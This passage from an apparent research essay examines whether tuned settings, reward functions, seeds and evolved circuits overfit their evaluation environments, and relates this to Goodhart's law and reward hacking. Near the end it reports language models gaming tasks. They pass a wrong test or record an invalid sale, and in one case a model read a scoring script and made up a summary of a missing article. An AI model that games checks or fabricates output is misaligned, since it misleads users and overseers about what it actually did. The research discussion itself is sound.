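The cautious variant, called backtracking, supports the same conclusion. It periodically replaces weak learners with saved copies of earlier, stronger ones. When it tuned the planner settings, the whole population learned to run fast, but none learned to cartwheel. A cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and falling lowers its score. Backtracking replaced the fallen learners with good runners before they could learn to roll, so a feature of the outer loop determined whether the exploit appeared.

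There is also a good case that the exploit is in the behaviour, since the cartwheel is a sequence of actions that earned training reward at every step. When Zhang and colleagues copied the networks and settings but not the collected data, average performance fell by 75% in the search over network settings and by 25% in the search over planner settings. The collected data isn't a tuned parameter, so the settings cannot account for the whole result.

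The two readings are compatible. The settings made the cartwheel reachable, and the policy then carried out the exploit. HalfCheetah is good evidence that tuning can determine whether an exploit appears, but it does not show an exploit stored only in the settings. A frozen-policy test, such as shortening the planning horizon of a cheetah that already cartwheels, could have helped separate the role of the settings from that of the policy, but Zhang and colleagues always retrained.

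Nathan Lambert, a co-author, discusses the case as an example of simulator exploitation in *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* (Interconnects). He also reports that DeepMind added the case to a public list of systems that satisfied a specification in unintended ways.

### Schedules that worked only once

Population-based training produces a schedule because it can change the settings during training, at about 60 points over 300 attempts. Zhang and colleagues took the best schedules and used them to train new learners on the same task in the same simulator, but the schedules did not reproduce their earlier results. On HalfCheetah, they did worse than fixed settings from random search and from Hyperband, a method that stops weak learners early. Some of the retrained learners broke the simulator again.

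This resembles overfitting to a single run. A schedule might lower the learning rate just after one learner has mastered a gait, but that timing is useless to a learner that masters it 50 attempts later. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in how the learners started could explain the failure. They had also warned that a schedule involves many more choices than a fixed configuration, so each choice is more likely to suit only that one run.

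The fixed settings did not transfer between environments either, but the robots and tasks also differed. A more informative test would retrain the same cheetah with the same settings in a second physics simulator that handles high speeds correctly. If the advantage vanished there, that would show it was specific to the first simulator.

Most of the tuning was still useful. When Zhang and colleagues retrained with new seeds, most searches beat the hand-tuned settings on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Final returns on Hopper were 1.5 to 2 times as high, with the one clear exception of random search over the planner settings. Gains were smaller on simpler tasks, and on a six-legged robot the hand-tuned settings did about as well as the tuned ones. Because these comparisons used new runs, they show that the gains were not just luck. But the runs used the original simulators, so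 the comparisons don't measure how much of each gain depends on the simulator.

### Reward functions fitted to one learner

Reward weights can also contain an exploit. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it beats another in the learning contexts used for design but loses to it across the wider range, which is almost the same pair of inequalities as above. A learning context consists of the algorithm, its settings and the task.

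The test task is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

As in the discount-factor comparison described earlier, the rankings of reward functions by true score had little in common when Booth and colleagues varied other parts of the learning context.

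| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairings) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Noise could explain part of this, since each score averaged only ten training runs and many functions may be about equally good. To check, Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases. One function gave −1 in three of the four states and 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. Over 1,000 further runs, its average true score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8, a gap too large for noise to explain.

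This also complicates the definition, because the advantage depends on two tuned parameters together. Changing either the reward function or the discount factor would remove it, so each passes the swap test. It makes more sense to attribute the advantage to the pair than to divide the credit between them.

In the study of 30 reward designers described earlier, 15 of the 22 eligible participants (68%) overfitted, but the criterion was easy to meet. A participant counted as overfitting if any discarded reward function beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps without hunger under any of three algorithms. Training lasted a million steps, so a difference of 2% of the training steps was enough, and each discarded function had three chances to reach it. But some gaps were much larger. One participant discarded a function that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger under one algorithm and submitted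 one that gave about 1,000.

Another result from the study is more similar to the example of the warehouse's time limit. Booth and colleagues computed the best possible policy for each submitted reward function, so no learning algorithm could distort the result. Of the 30 functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible.

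For example, one participant's reward function gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. In the small grid, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. An agent that leaves the water reaches the food without becoming thirsty about 73% of the time (0.9³) in the easy layout and 39% (0.9⁹) in the hard one. In the hard layout, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and collect 0.5 per step, which gives a true score of zero because the agent never eats.

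The policy maximises the reward that the designer wrote, and the mistake is in the four numbers. A relocation test would reveal it immediately. But selection may not have caused the mistake. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by ranking how good each state seemed, and few considered how rewards add up over time. The layout also changed at random with each new training run, so they were not tuning in a fixed environment. The case shows that a tuned parameter can contain an environment-specific fault, but it is weak evidence that selection introduced the fault.

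Designers commonly tune rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews published reward functions for self-driving cars. Designers described their process for eight publications, and in all eight they had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer than they trained policies during tuning, so the reward function is used under conditions that nobody tested. Comparisons between algorithms also tend to favour whichever one the designers used during tuning.

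They consider trial and error acceptable in two situations. A designer may tune extra rewards that only guide learning, as long as the true reward stays separate. The designer may also revise the true reward if observed behaviour changes their understanding of what they want.

### Tuning the procedure that writes the rewards

Programs that use language models to write and revise reward functions add another level of settings, such as how many candidates to generate and what feedback to give the model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests 30 such design choices, some from earlier methods and some new, across three methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and keeping the policy from the point in training at which it earned the most reward.

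The earlier papers had mostly tested their choices within particular methods and environments. Some of those choices may have suited only the original benchmarks, which would explain the poor transfer. But many of the measured effects were small or inconclusive, so some choices may help too little for the experiment to detect.

The same paper also reports a search that transferred well. The search covered 24 configurations of the reward-writing procedure on four robot-arm tasks and stopped when one led the starting method by about 0.2 in benchmark score. The paper then compares the resulting procedure, and a version that differed in one setting, with earlier methods on 21 tasks. These two ranked first and second overall, even when every task used during development was excluded.

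A likely reason is that the procedure writes a new reward function for each task, so its own settings don't need to contain the right reward weights for a particular robot. A fixed reward function's only settings are those weights. The search was also short, which limited how much it could overfit.

### A lucky seed in a game program

Many game programs use random numbers to choose their moves, and fixing the random seed makes such a program play the same way every time. St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI*, treated the seed as a tuned parameter. For 9×9 Go, they played each of 32 Black seeds against each of 32 White seeds and kept the seed with the most wins for each colour. They did the same with 100 seeds per colour in chess and in Havannah, a board game about connecting edges and corners. They also applied the method to a simplified version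 of Batoo, a relative of Go.

The chosen seeds won 62% of games against new seeds in Go and 71% in Batoo, but only about 54% in Havannah and chess. If all seeds were equally strong, the chosen ones would have done no better than the original program. A good seed helps when the program already has a reasonable chance of finding the right move at a critical point, because fixing the seed makes it find that move every time.

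The advantage extended to a different program. On a 5×5 Go board, St-Pierre and colleagues tuned the seed in games between copies of one program, then used that seed to play Black against an older program that works differently. At the older program's four highest levels, Black won 73% of games with the chosen seed and between 6% and 11% with random seeds. For White, choosing the seed made almost no difference.

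However, the result reversed against an opponent that learned. This opponent was the same program, except that it could choose its own seed before each game and record which seeds had won. In Go, it learned to beat any fixed seed every time after fewer than 128 games as Black and about 32 as White. The other three games gave similar results.

The seed meets the first part of the definition because the program's code is identical before and after tuning, and choosing another seed removes the advantage. Whether that advantage is an exploit depends on the target distribution. The chosen seed is a real improvement if the program will play single games against strangers, but it is worse than choosing one at random if the program will play the same opponent hundreds of times.

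Picking one of 100 seeds takes less than seven bits of information, yet it raised the win rate on the small board from about 10% to 73%.

### A circuit that depended on one chip

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used a search to design an electronic circuit on a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the chip, whose wiring is set by bits in its memory. Thompson used a 10×10 corner of it, which took 1,800 bits to specify. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components. The chip's cells react in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

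The search began with 50 random bit strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played the tones for five seconds and measured how clearly the output distinguished them. It then bred the next 50 from the better strings, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations and roughly two weeks of testing, the output appeared perfect on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed a randomly chosen cell at a constant value, measured the circuit again and undid the change if performance had dropped. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic effects on their neighbours.

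*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, reports that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Both were part of the evaluation environment because the search tested every candidate on the same chip in the same room.

*Evolution in Materio* describes a later and even more fragile result, in which a search found settings that let a liquid-crystal device tell a 100 Hz tone from a 5 kHz tone. The settings no longer worked when the experimenters reloaded them into the same device, but the behaviour returned after two or three more generations of search. The settings had apparently depended on the state of the material at the time, which the reload did not restore.

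These systems have no inner loop. The search sets the bits from outside, like tuned parameters, but the bits also directly determine how the circuit responds to a tone, like a policy. So there is no useful answer to whether the exploit sits in the parameters or in the policy. The swap and relocation tests still work because they only require changing the bits or the chip.

### When every weight is a setting

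Jordan and colleagues imagine an extreme algorithm in which every number in the policy is a tuned parameter, which raises the same difficulty for learning systems. Training does nothing, so it cannot exploit the environment, and any exploit sits in the tuned parameters. If a gradient-based learner arrived at the same numbers, the exploit would sit in the policy, even though the two systems would behave identically in every environment.

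The distinction is therefore about how a number got its value, and two systems with the same numbers can differ in this respect. It matters in practice when somebody discards the trained network and trains a new one. An exploit held in a setting comes back because the setting is unchanged, but one that only the old network had learned may not. The warehouse robot would still abandon distant parcels after any amount of retraining, as long as the value in the settings file stayed at 45 seconds. Some of the retrained cheetahs broke the simulator again, so their settings reliably led to the exploit even though the policy carried it out.

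Jordan and colleagues' example also shows why the number of tuned values matters. A search over 2,500 warehouse configurations can carry only about 11 bits of information from the evaluation scores into the chosen settings, while a search over 1,800 circuit bits or millions of weights can carry far more, including details no designer would think to check.

### What inspecting the policy can miss

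An inspector who examined only the warehouse robot's network would miss a time limit in the settings file. The inspector could correctly report that nothing in the policy makes the robot abandon distant parcels, but the time limit would still cause it to fail in the next customer's building.

PETS has a similar problem. Its neural networks only predict how the body will move. The preference for cartwheels comes from the reward for speed and the planner that maximises it. Someone inspecting the networks would find a model that predicts rolling well, as a good model of that body should. Someone inspecting the Go program would find the same code as before tuning.

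Watching the behaviour works better in some cases, since anyone who sees the cheetah cartwheel knows that something unexpected has happened. But behaviour can also look faultless in the evaluation environment. In the tuning building, the 45-second limit only ever interrupts robots stuck in traffic, so the rule would seem sensible to an observer.

Inspecting the policy is still useful, because trained policies can also learn to game their rewards. But finding no sign of intent in the policy is little evidence against exploits that don't require intent. To find those, an inspector also needs the settings, a record of the configurations the search tried, and some runs under changed conditions.

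Such runs are practical in some cases. In the HalfCheetah study, random search used 12,000 attempts to tune one group of settings, while retraining one configuration with five seeds took 1,500. A swap test compares two configurations, so it would take about 3,000 attempts, a quarter as many as the search. A relocation test would need about 3,000 more for each additional environment, and somebody would first have to build that environment.

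Testing one setting at a time can also miss an exploit that is spread over several. In one corner of Thompson's chip, fixing any single cell lowered performance by too little to measure, so the program kept each change. Once it had fixed all of these cells, the circuit was noticeably worse, and Thompson had to sort out that corner by hand while watching the oscilloscope. Someone inspecting tuned parameters would likewise need to change settings in groups as well as individually.

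## Is this a form of proxy gaming?

The robot that gives up after 45 seconds scores well in the building where its designers tuned it and badly in many others. The case for calling this proxy gaming rests on three premises:

1. The outer loop optimises a score.
2. That score, measured in one environment, stands in for performance across the target distribution.
3. Optimising a stand-in can reward things that do not serve the goal.

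If all three hold, a configuration can win a search in ways that don't help achieve the goal, which is proxy gaming. Determining whether this happened in a given search requires testing in other environments.

### Does the outer loop optimise a stand-in?

Even simple procedures, such as scoring a fixed list and keeping the best, can count as optimisation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to any search process that produces a sequence of candidates and tends to move towards higher scores, even if it never finds the best one. A random search fits this description if we take the sequence to be the best configurations found so far. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from an even simpler model, in which somebody sets a threshold and accepts every option that scores above it. Keeping the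 best of 2,500 configurations is equivalent to setting the threshold so high that only one passes.

The score in one building is a proxy only if the target distribution includes other buildings, as it does for a company with forty customers. Otherwise, the score measures the goal itself, apart from noise.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on defining reward hacking, adds two requirements. The proxy must be reasonable to begin with, because optimising a reward unrelated to the goal is just a mistake. There must also be a threshold for what counts as a bad outcome, since falling short of the best possible result isn't necessarily hacking.

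The earlier example, in which robust configurations average 70 parcels and specialised ones average 60, meets both requirements. Across the whole list, the score in the tuning building correlates with true merit at about 0.42, so it is a rough but reasonable guide. But a search over fifty configurations of each kind does worse than a random draw.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The idea that optimising a proxy can go wrong is a version of *Goodhart's law*. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

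| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for the difference between measure and goal | A configuration wins because of a lucky seed |
| Extremal | Very high values of the measure lie where its usual relationship to the goal breaks down | A cheetah moves so fast that its simulator fails |
| Causal | Somebody acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, without improving the goal | Somebody trains a model on the validation examples |
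| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | A contestant climbs a leaderboard with random labels |

Overfitting to noise is an example of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because any inexact measure differs from the goal and selection favours options whose scores are well above their true value.

Environment quirks can be regressional or extremal. If forty buildings each suit some configurations slightly better than others, for many small and unrelated reasons, the quirks are regressional, and the gains behave like noise that repeated runs cannot remove. The 45-second limit is an extremal case. Suppose that shortening the limit from 90 seconds to 60 frees the robot from traffic jams in every building, but going below 60 makes it abandon parcels wherever routes are long. The tuning building is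 then a good guide to the others only down to 60 seconds. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built to withstand.

Scoring bugs are usually extremal too, if only unusual configurations trigger them. A bug that raises every score equally does no harm.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to including the regressional variant in the list, arguing that it doesn't resemble what the original law described and that any definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. If the objection is right, a search that picks a lucky configuration suffers from the optimizer's curse but not from Goodhart's law, and only quirks and bugs remain as candidates for proxy gaming.

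The distinction also matters in practice. Shrinking the scores towards the average removes the predictable disappointment that noise causes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, points out that such corrections assume a realistic model of the errors. Such a model is harder to build for extremal errors, because the search looks for options that seem good under whatever model the designers use. For example, a designer who has never thought about long routes will not include them in an error model.

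Ordinary tuning in a fixed environment has no adversary, since a simulated building has no goals. But *Embedded Agency* warns that a large and rich enough search space will contain some options that carry out adversarial strategies, even if nobody put them there. A search space of five numbers for a warehouse robot is unlikely to contain such options, but a space of prompts or whole programs is much more likely to.

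### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions in the same environment. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward and lower the other. If no pair of policies does this, the reward functions are unhackable.

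Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to the owner. Rewarding it for both the attic and the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, because any improvement in the proxy gains the owner at least one point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one.

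The definition compares two reward functions in one environment, but the warehouse designers use one objective in many environments, so it doesn't literally apply to them. It does apply if we treat the forty buildings as a single environment in which every run starts in a randomly chosen building. The true reward then counts deliveries in all the buildings, while the proxy counts only those in the tuning building and so ranks configurations exactly as the tuning score does. Described this way, the designers make the same kind of mistake as the owner who forgets rooms, except that they leave out buildings. If we count the time limit as part of the policy, the limits of 45 and 90 seconds form a hackable pair whenever the shorter one scores higher in the tuning building but lower on average across all the buildings.

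So the definition can cover selection over configurations, but it is so broad that almost any search meets it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. They also prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. But nothing guarantees that the score in one particular building is such a proxy. With 2,500 configurations, the score would have to avoid reversing the true order of any of about 3.1 million pairs.

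Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The navigation robot that transferred well after 1,000 trials is an example, since its search very probably included at least one pair of policies that the proxy put in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs that differ little in true reward, or measuring how many policies the proxy misorders. The second approach seems to require assumptions about which policies a search is likely to reach.

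### When more selection hurts

How much harm selection does depends largely on the *tail* of the errors, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of all configurations have a merit of 70 and half have a merit of 60, and that the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a configuration with score s has a merit of 70 is

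p(s − 70) / (p(s − 70) + p(s − 60)),

where p is the probability density of the errors. The table shows the resulting expected merit for three error distributions with the same standard deviation.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| 100 | 69.7 | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| 150 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 66.1 |
| 300 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 65.4 |

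To score 150, a configuration with a merit of 60 needs an error of 90, while one with a merit of 70 needs an error of 80. Under normal errors, the larger error is about 4,900 times less likely, so a score of 150 is almost proof of high merit. Under Student-t errors, it is only 1.6 times less likely, so the score is weak evidence of merit, and even at a score of 300 the expected merit is close to 65, the average of all configurations. Laplace errors lie in between. Each additional point of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor, however large the error is, so above 70 a higher score gives no further information about merit.

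Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind for errors that are independent of merit. If merit has no upper limit and large errors become rare quickly enough, as normally distributed errors do, the expected merit of the options above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If errors are roughly heavy-tailed and merit has a much lighter tail, the expected merit eventually falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises, which is no better than picking at random.

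In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options. This correlation turns negative when the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, which is heavy-tailed. Their rough rule for such cases is that keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options may be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. That fraction is about 14% at a correlation of 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A search that keeps one configuration out of 2,500 is far more selective, so with heavy-tailed errors even an excellent proxy would offer little protection against this effect.

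Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter. In the benign form, which occurs with normally distributed errors, the measure gradually stops being informative among the top options, but the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

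These results also cover errors that depend on merit, which is the more realistic case for tuning. If merit and error are jointly normal, each extra point of score changes the expected merit by

(variance of merit + covariance) / variance of score.

Suppose merit has a standard deviation of 5, error has a standard deviation of 12, and their correlation is −0.5. The covariance is then −30, and the formula gives −5/109. Expected merit falls by about 0.05 for each extra point of score, even though neither merit nor error is heavy-tailed. But the score is negatively correlated with merit across the whole list, so it was never a reasonable proxy for merit.

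A score can also be a good guide overall but a poor one among the highest-scoring options. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the errors are normal but have the largest variance at low merit, extreme selection picks the options with the largest variance, however poor they are. In one of the paper's simulations, the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, yet more selection still made the result worse. The table for robust and specialised configurations followed the same pattern, with the winner's average approaching 60 as the search grew.

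### A tuned recommender with the wrong simulated user

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case that closely resembles tuning in one environment. A recommender offers a user one item per round, represented by a number. The user says whether the number should have been higher or lower, and the recommender adjusts its next offer. A single tuned parameter, the step size, determines the size of the adjustment. The user's taste drifts towards what the recommender has already offered.

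In one experiment, each of 100,000 sampled step sizes was scored over 100 rounds with a simulated user whose taste drifted too little. The real user's taste drifted more, but everything else was the same, including the formula for satisfaction. The scores with the simulated user and the real user had a correlation of 0.8.

A step size of 0.19 had the highest score in the simulation, 61,099, but scored only 986 with the real user. The best step size for the real user was not much larger, at 0.31, and would have scored 56,539.

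The formula helps to explain the large gap. A round can earn up to 100,000 points if the offer matches the user's current taste almost exactly, but earns about 100 if the offer misses by 0.1. A high total therefore depends on a few near-perfect matches, and a change in how the user's taste moves can eliminate them. The differences between the two scores were heavy-tailed, consistent with the theory. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that this toy model is not compelling evidence about practice. They use it to criticise tests on fixed data, which cannot show how a deployed system will change its users.

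It is hard to say which kind of tail is typical of real tuning. An accuracy score cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much any quirk can add, while the simulated cheetah's speed had no such limit. This difference may partly explain why researchers found little overfitting on image benchmarks but a dramatic case in a physics simulator.

### Best-of-n selection

The closest parallel from research on proxy gaming is *best-of-n* selection. A language model writes n answers to a question, a *reward model* trained on human preferences scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The language model does not change. As in tuning, a fixed scorer only selects among candidates, and scoring the same answer again would not remove the scorer's errors.

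A standard measure of how much selection has taken place is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of selected answers with the distribution of ordinary ones. Let u be the fraction of ordinary answers that score below the selected one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

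ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n. At n = 100, this gives about 3.6 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At n = 2,500, it gives about 6.8. The same figures apply if designers draw n configurations at random and keep the best. They depend only on n, and not on whether the score is any good.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and is not always exact. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero no matter how many answers it writes.

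In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what selection does to true quality. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model define true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As n grew, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

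d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues had chosen this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

They attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant, because the score could never fall if the only errors were normally distributed and independent of quality. In the extremal variant, for instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when it no longer improves the answer. They did not expect to see the adversarial variant, because language models in 2022 were too weak for it.

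*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n as a case of the winner's curse and lists four ways true quality can change as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. More complicated patterns are possible in principle. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than the curve relating an answer's rank to its average true quality, so a single peak is guaranteed only if the rank curve also has one.

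Declines seem to be fairly uncommon with real reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with up to 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing programs. One reward model did best with two answers and lost about 6 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others lowered correctness from the start, by between about 8 and 17 points. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of the two reward models they sampled mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too.

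These results cover only the range of n tested. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n selection is almost unaffected by the top fraction δ of the score distribution until n approaches 1/δ. Suppose one configuration in 1,000 triggers a bug in the warehouse simulator. A search over ten configurations has about a 1% chance of including one that does, but a search over 2,500 has about a 92% chance. A designer whose small searches have always transferred well therefore has little evidence about whether a large one will. This is consistent with the remark in *Embedded Agency* that the variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger, starting with the regressional one.

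### Three objections

El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. The goal is accuracy over all future data, and the measure is accuracy on a sample. Gao and colleagues also call overfitting a special case of the law. One could object that proxy gaming involves a wrong objective, whereas the warehouse designers chose the right objective and measured it in too few places. But the tuned recommender supports counting overfitting as proxy gaming, because its designers counted the right thing and the winner was still nearly useless to the real user.

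The objection identifies a real difference, which designers can test for by scoring the winner in a new environment with the same objective. The score falls if the original sample was too narrow, but it can stay high if the objective was wrong, even while users remain dissatisfied. The simulated humanoids that scored well but looked unnatural to human raters had this second problem, and testing them in more environments would not have exposed it.

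Another objection is that more data fixes overfitting but not a wrong objective, but whether it fixes overfitting depends on the data. More runs in the same building reduce only the noise, and even data from more buildings would not remove a bug in the scoring code used for all of them.

More data also helps in cases that everyone accepts as proxy gaming. Gao and colleagues found that, above a minimum of about 2,000 comparisons, training reward models on more comparisons improved the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. So the fact that more data helps with overfitting can't be what distinguishes it from proxy gaming.

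The usual definitions of gaming don't require intent, which answers the last objection, that nothing in a parameter search intends to cheat. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Skalse and colleagues introduce reward hacking with examples that include an electronic circuit found by an evolutionary search. The circuit was supposed to generate an oscillating signal, but it picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead. It had no intentions, and its output depended on those computers being there.

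By these definitions, a configuration that wins because of a quirk of its building is a case of proxy gaming. One that wins because of a lucky seed counts only if one accepts the regressional variant as part of Goodhart's law, and even then the word "gaming" fits it poorly.

### Trained models that game their tasks

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering, provide examples of gaming by the policy itself. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score highly through an action that its developers or users did not intend. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a programming task includes a test with a wrong expected answer, and a model games the task by writing code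 that passes that test.

All the leading 2025 models they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was asked to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. It read the scoring program, which checked only that every answer existed and had the right format, and then made up a summary of the missing article. By contrast, the search for a warehouse configuration never reads the code that counts deliveries, and the 45-second limit was chosen only because somebody tried it and it scored well.

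In four pairs of models with published weights, additional reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. The increase was much larger on programming tasks, which were also part of the training. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the weaker models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

It is less clear how deliberate the behaviour is. Every model with adjustable effort gamed tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, though the effect was weak and varied between settings. If the models gamed on impulse, more time to reason might have led them to reconsider and game less. But the two Claude models gamed at least as often without reasoning as with it.

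Telling a model not to exploit particular features of a task, or allowing it to give up, reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it. Such instructions have no effect on a tuned parameter, which is a number in a settings file.

The two kinds of gaming also differ in how they carry over to new environments. The 45-second limit scores lower when tested in a second building, which exposes the problem. The trained models' tendency to game, however, carried over to tasks unlike those in their training. Such a policy may find a different exploit in each new environment and keep scoring well, so a good score in a second environment would not rule out this kind of gaming.

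## When AI agents do the tuning

Language-model agents can now run the outer loop themselves, proposing a change, starting the trial, reading the score and deciding what to try next. A conventional tuning program only picks values for settings that somebody has listed, but an agent can rewrite the training code, the prompts or a whole *harness*, meaning the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that began with a simple harness of about 130 lines for answering questions about company documents. The agent made the harness research each question several times in parallel and merge the answers, and its last three changes raised the number of attempts to four, then five, then six.

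AI agents can also run these searches unattended. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model, and in two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, as Fortune (2026) reports.

An agent may also understand how the scoring works and deliberately exploit its weaknesses, as the reasoning models described earlier sometimes did. But an agent can also use this understanding to help prevent overfitting. In *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a tool for discarding candidates when it suspects their validation scores are inflated.

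### A research loop, step by step

Karpathy's program, called autoresearch, keeps a change if the score improves and reverts it otherwise. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used the same kind of loop for an app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. The software has to work out from a noisy automatic transcript which verses somebody recited, and then split the transcript by verse. Each run started from an empty program and lasted for at most 30 experiments or one hour:

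1. The agent reads the instructions and the current program. It may edit the program, but not the instructions, the table of verses or the scoring script.
2. It picks one idea, edits the program and saves the new version in the version history.
3. It runs the scoring script, which adds up the errors in identifying verses, splitting transcripts and rejecting recordings that contain no recitation. Lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.
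4. It logs the result. If the score improved, the new version becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the agent restores the old one.
5. It returns to step 2, and stops early if about 15 experiments bring no improvement.

This search is adaptive because every new idea builds on the incumbent. Step 4 sets no minimum margin, so an edit that happens to suit these recordings can become the incumbent.

### Three sources of a gap

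The version a loop selects often scores worse on test data than on the validation data that guided the search. This can happen for three reasons, and each requires different evidence.

| Source of the gap | How it arises | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind selection | The search keeps high scores without regard to why they are high, so it also keeps luck | The selected version does worse on fresh data from the same source, but a version fixed in advance does not |
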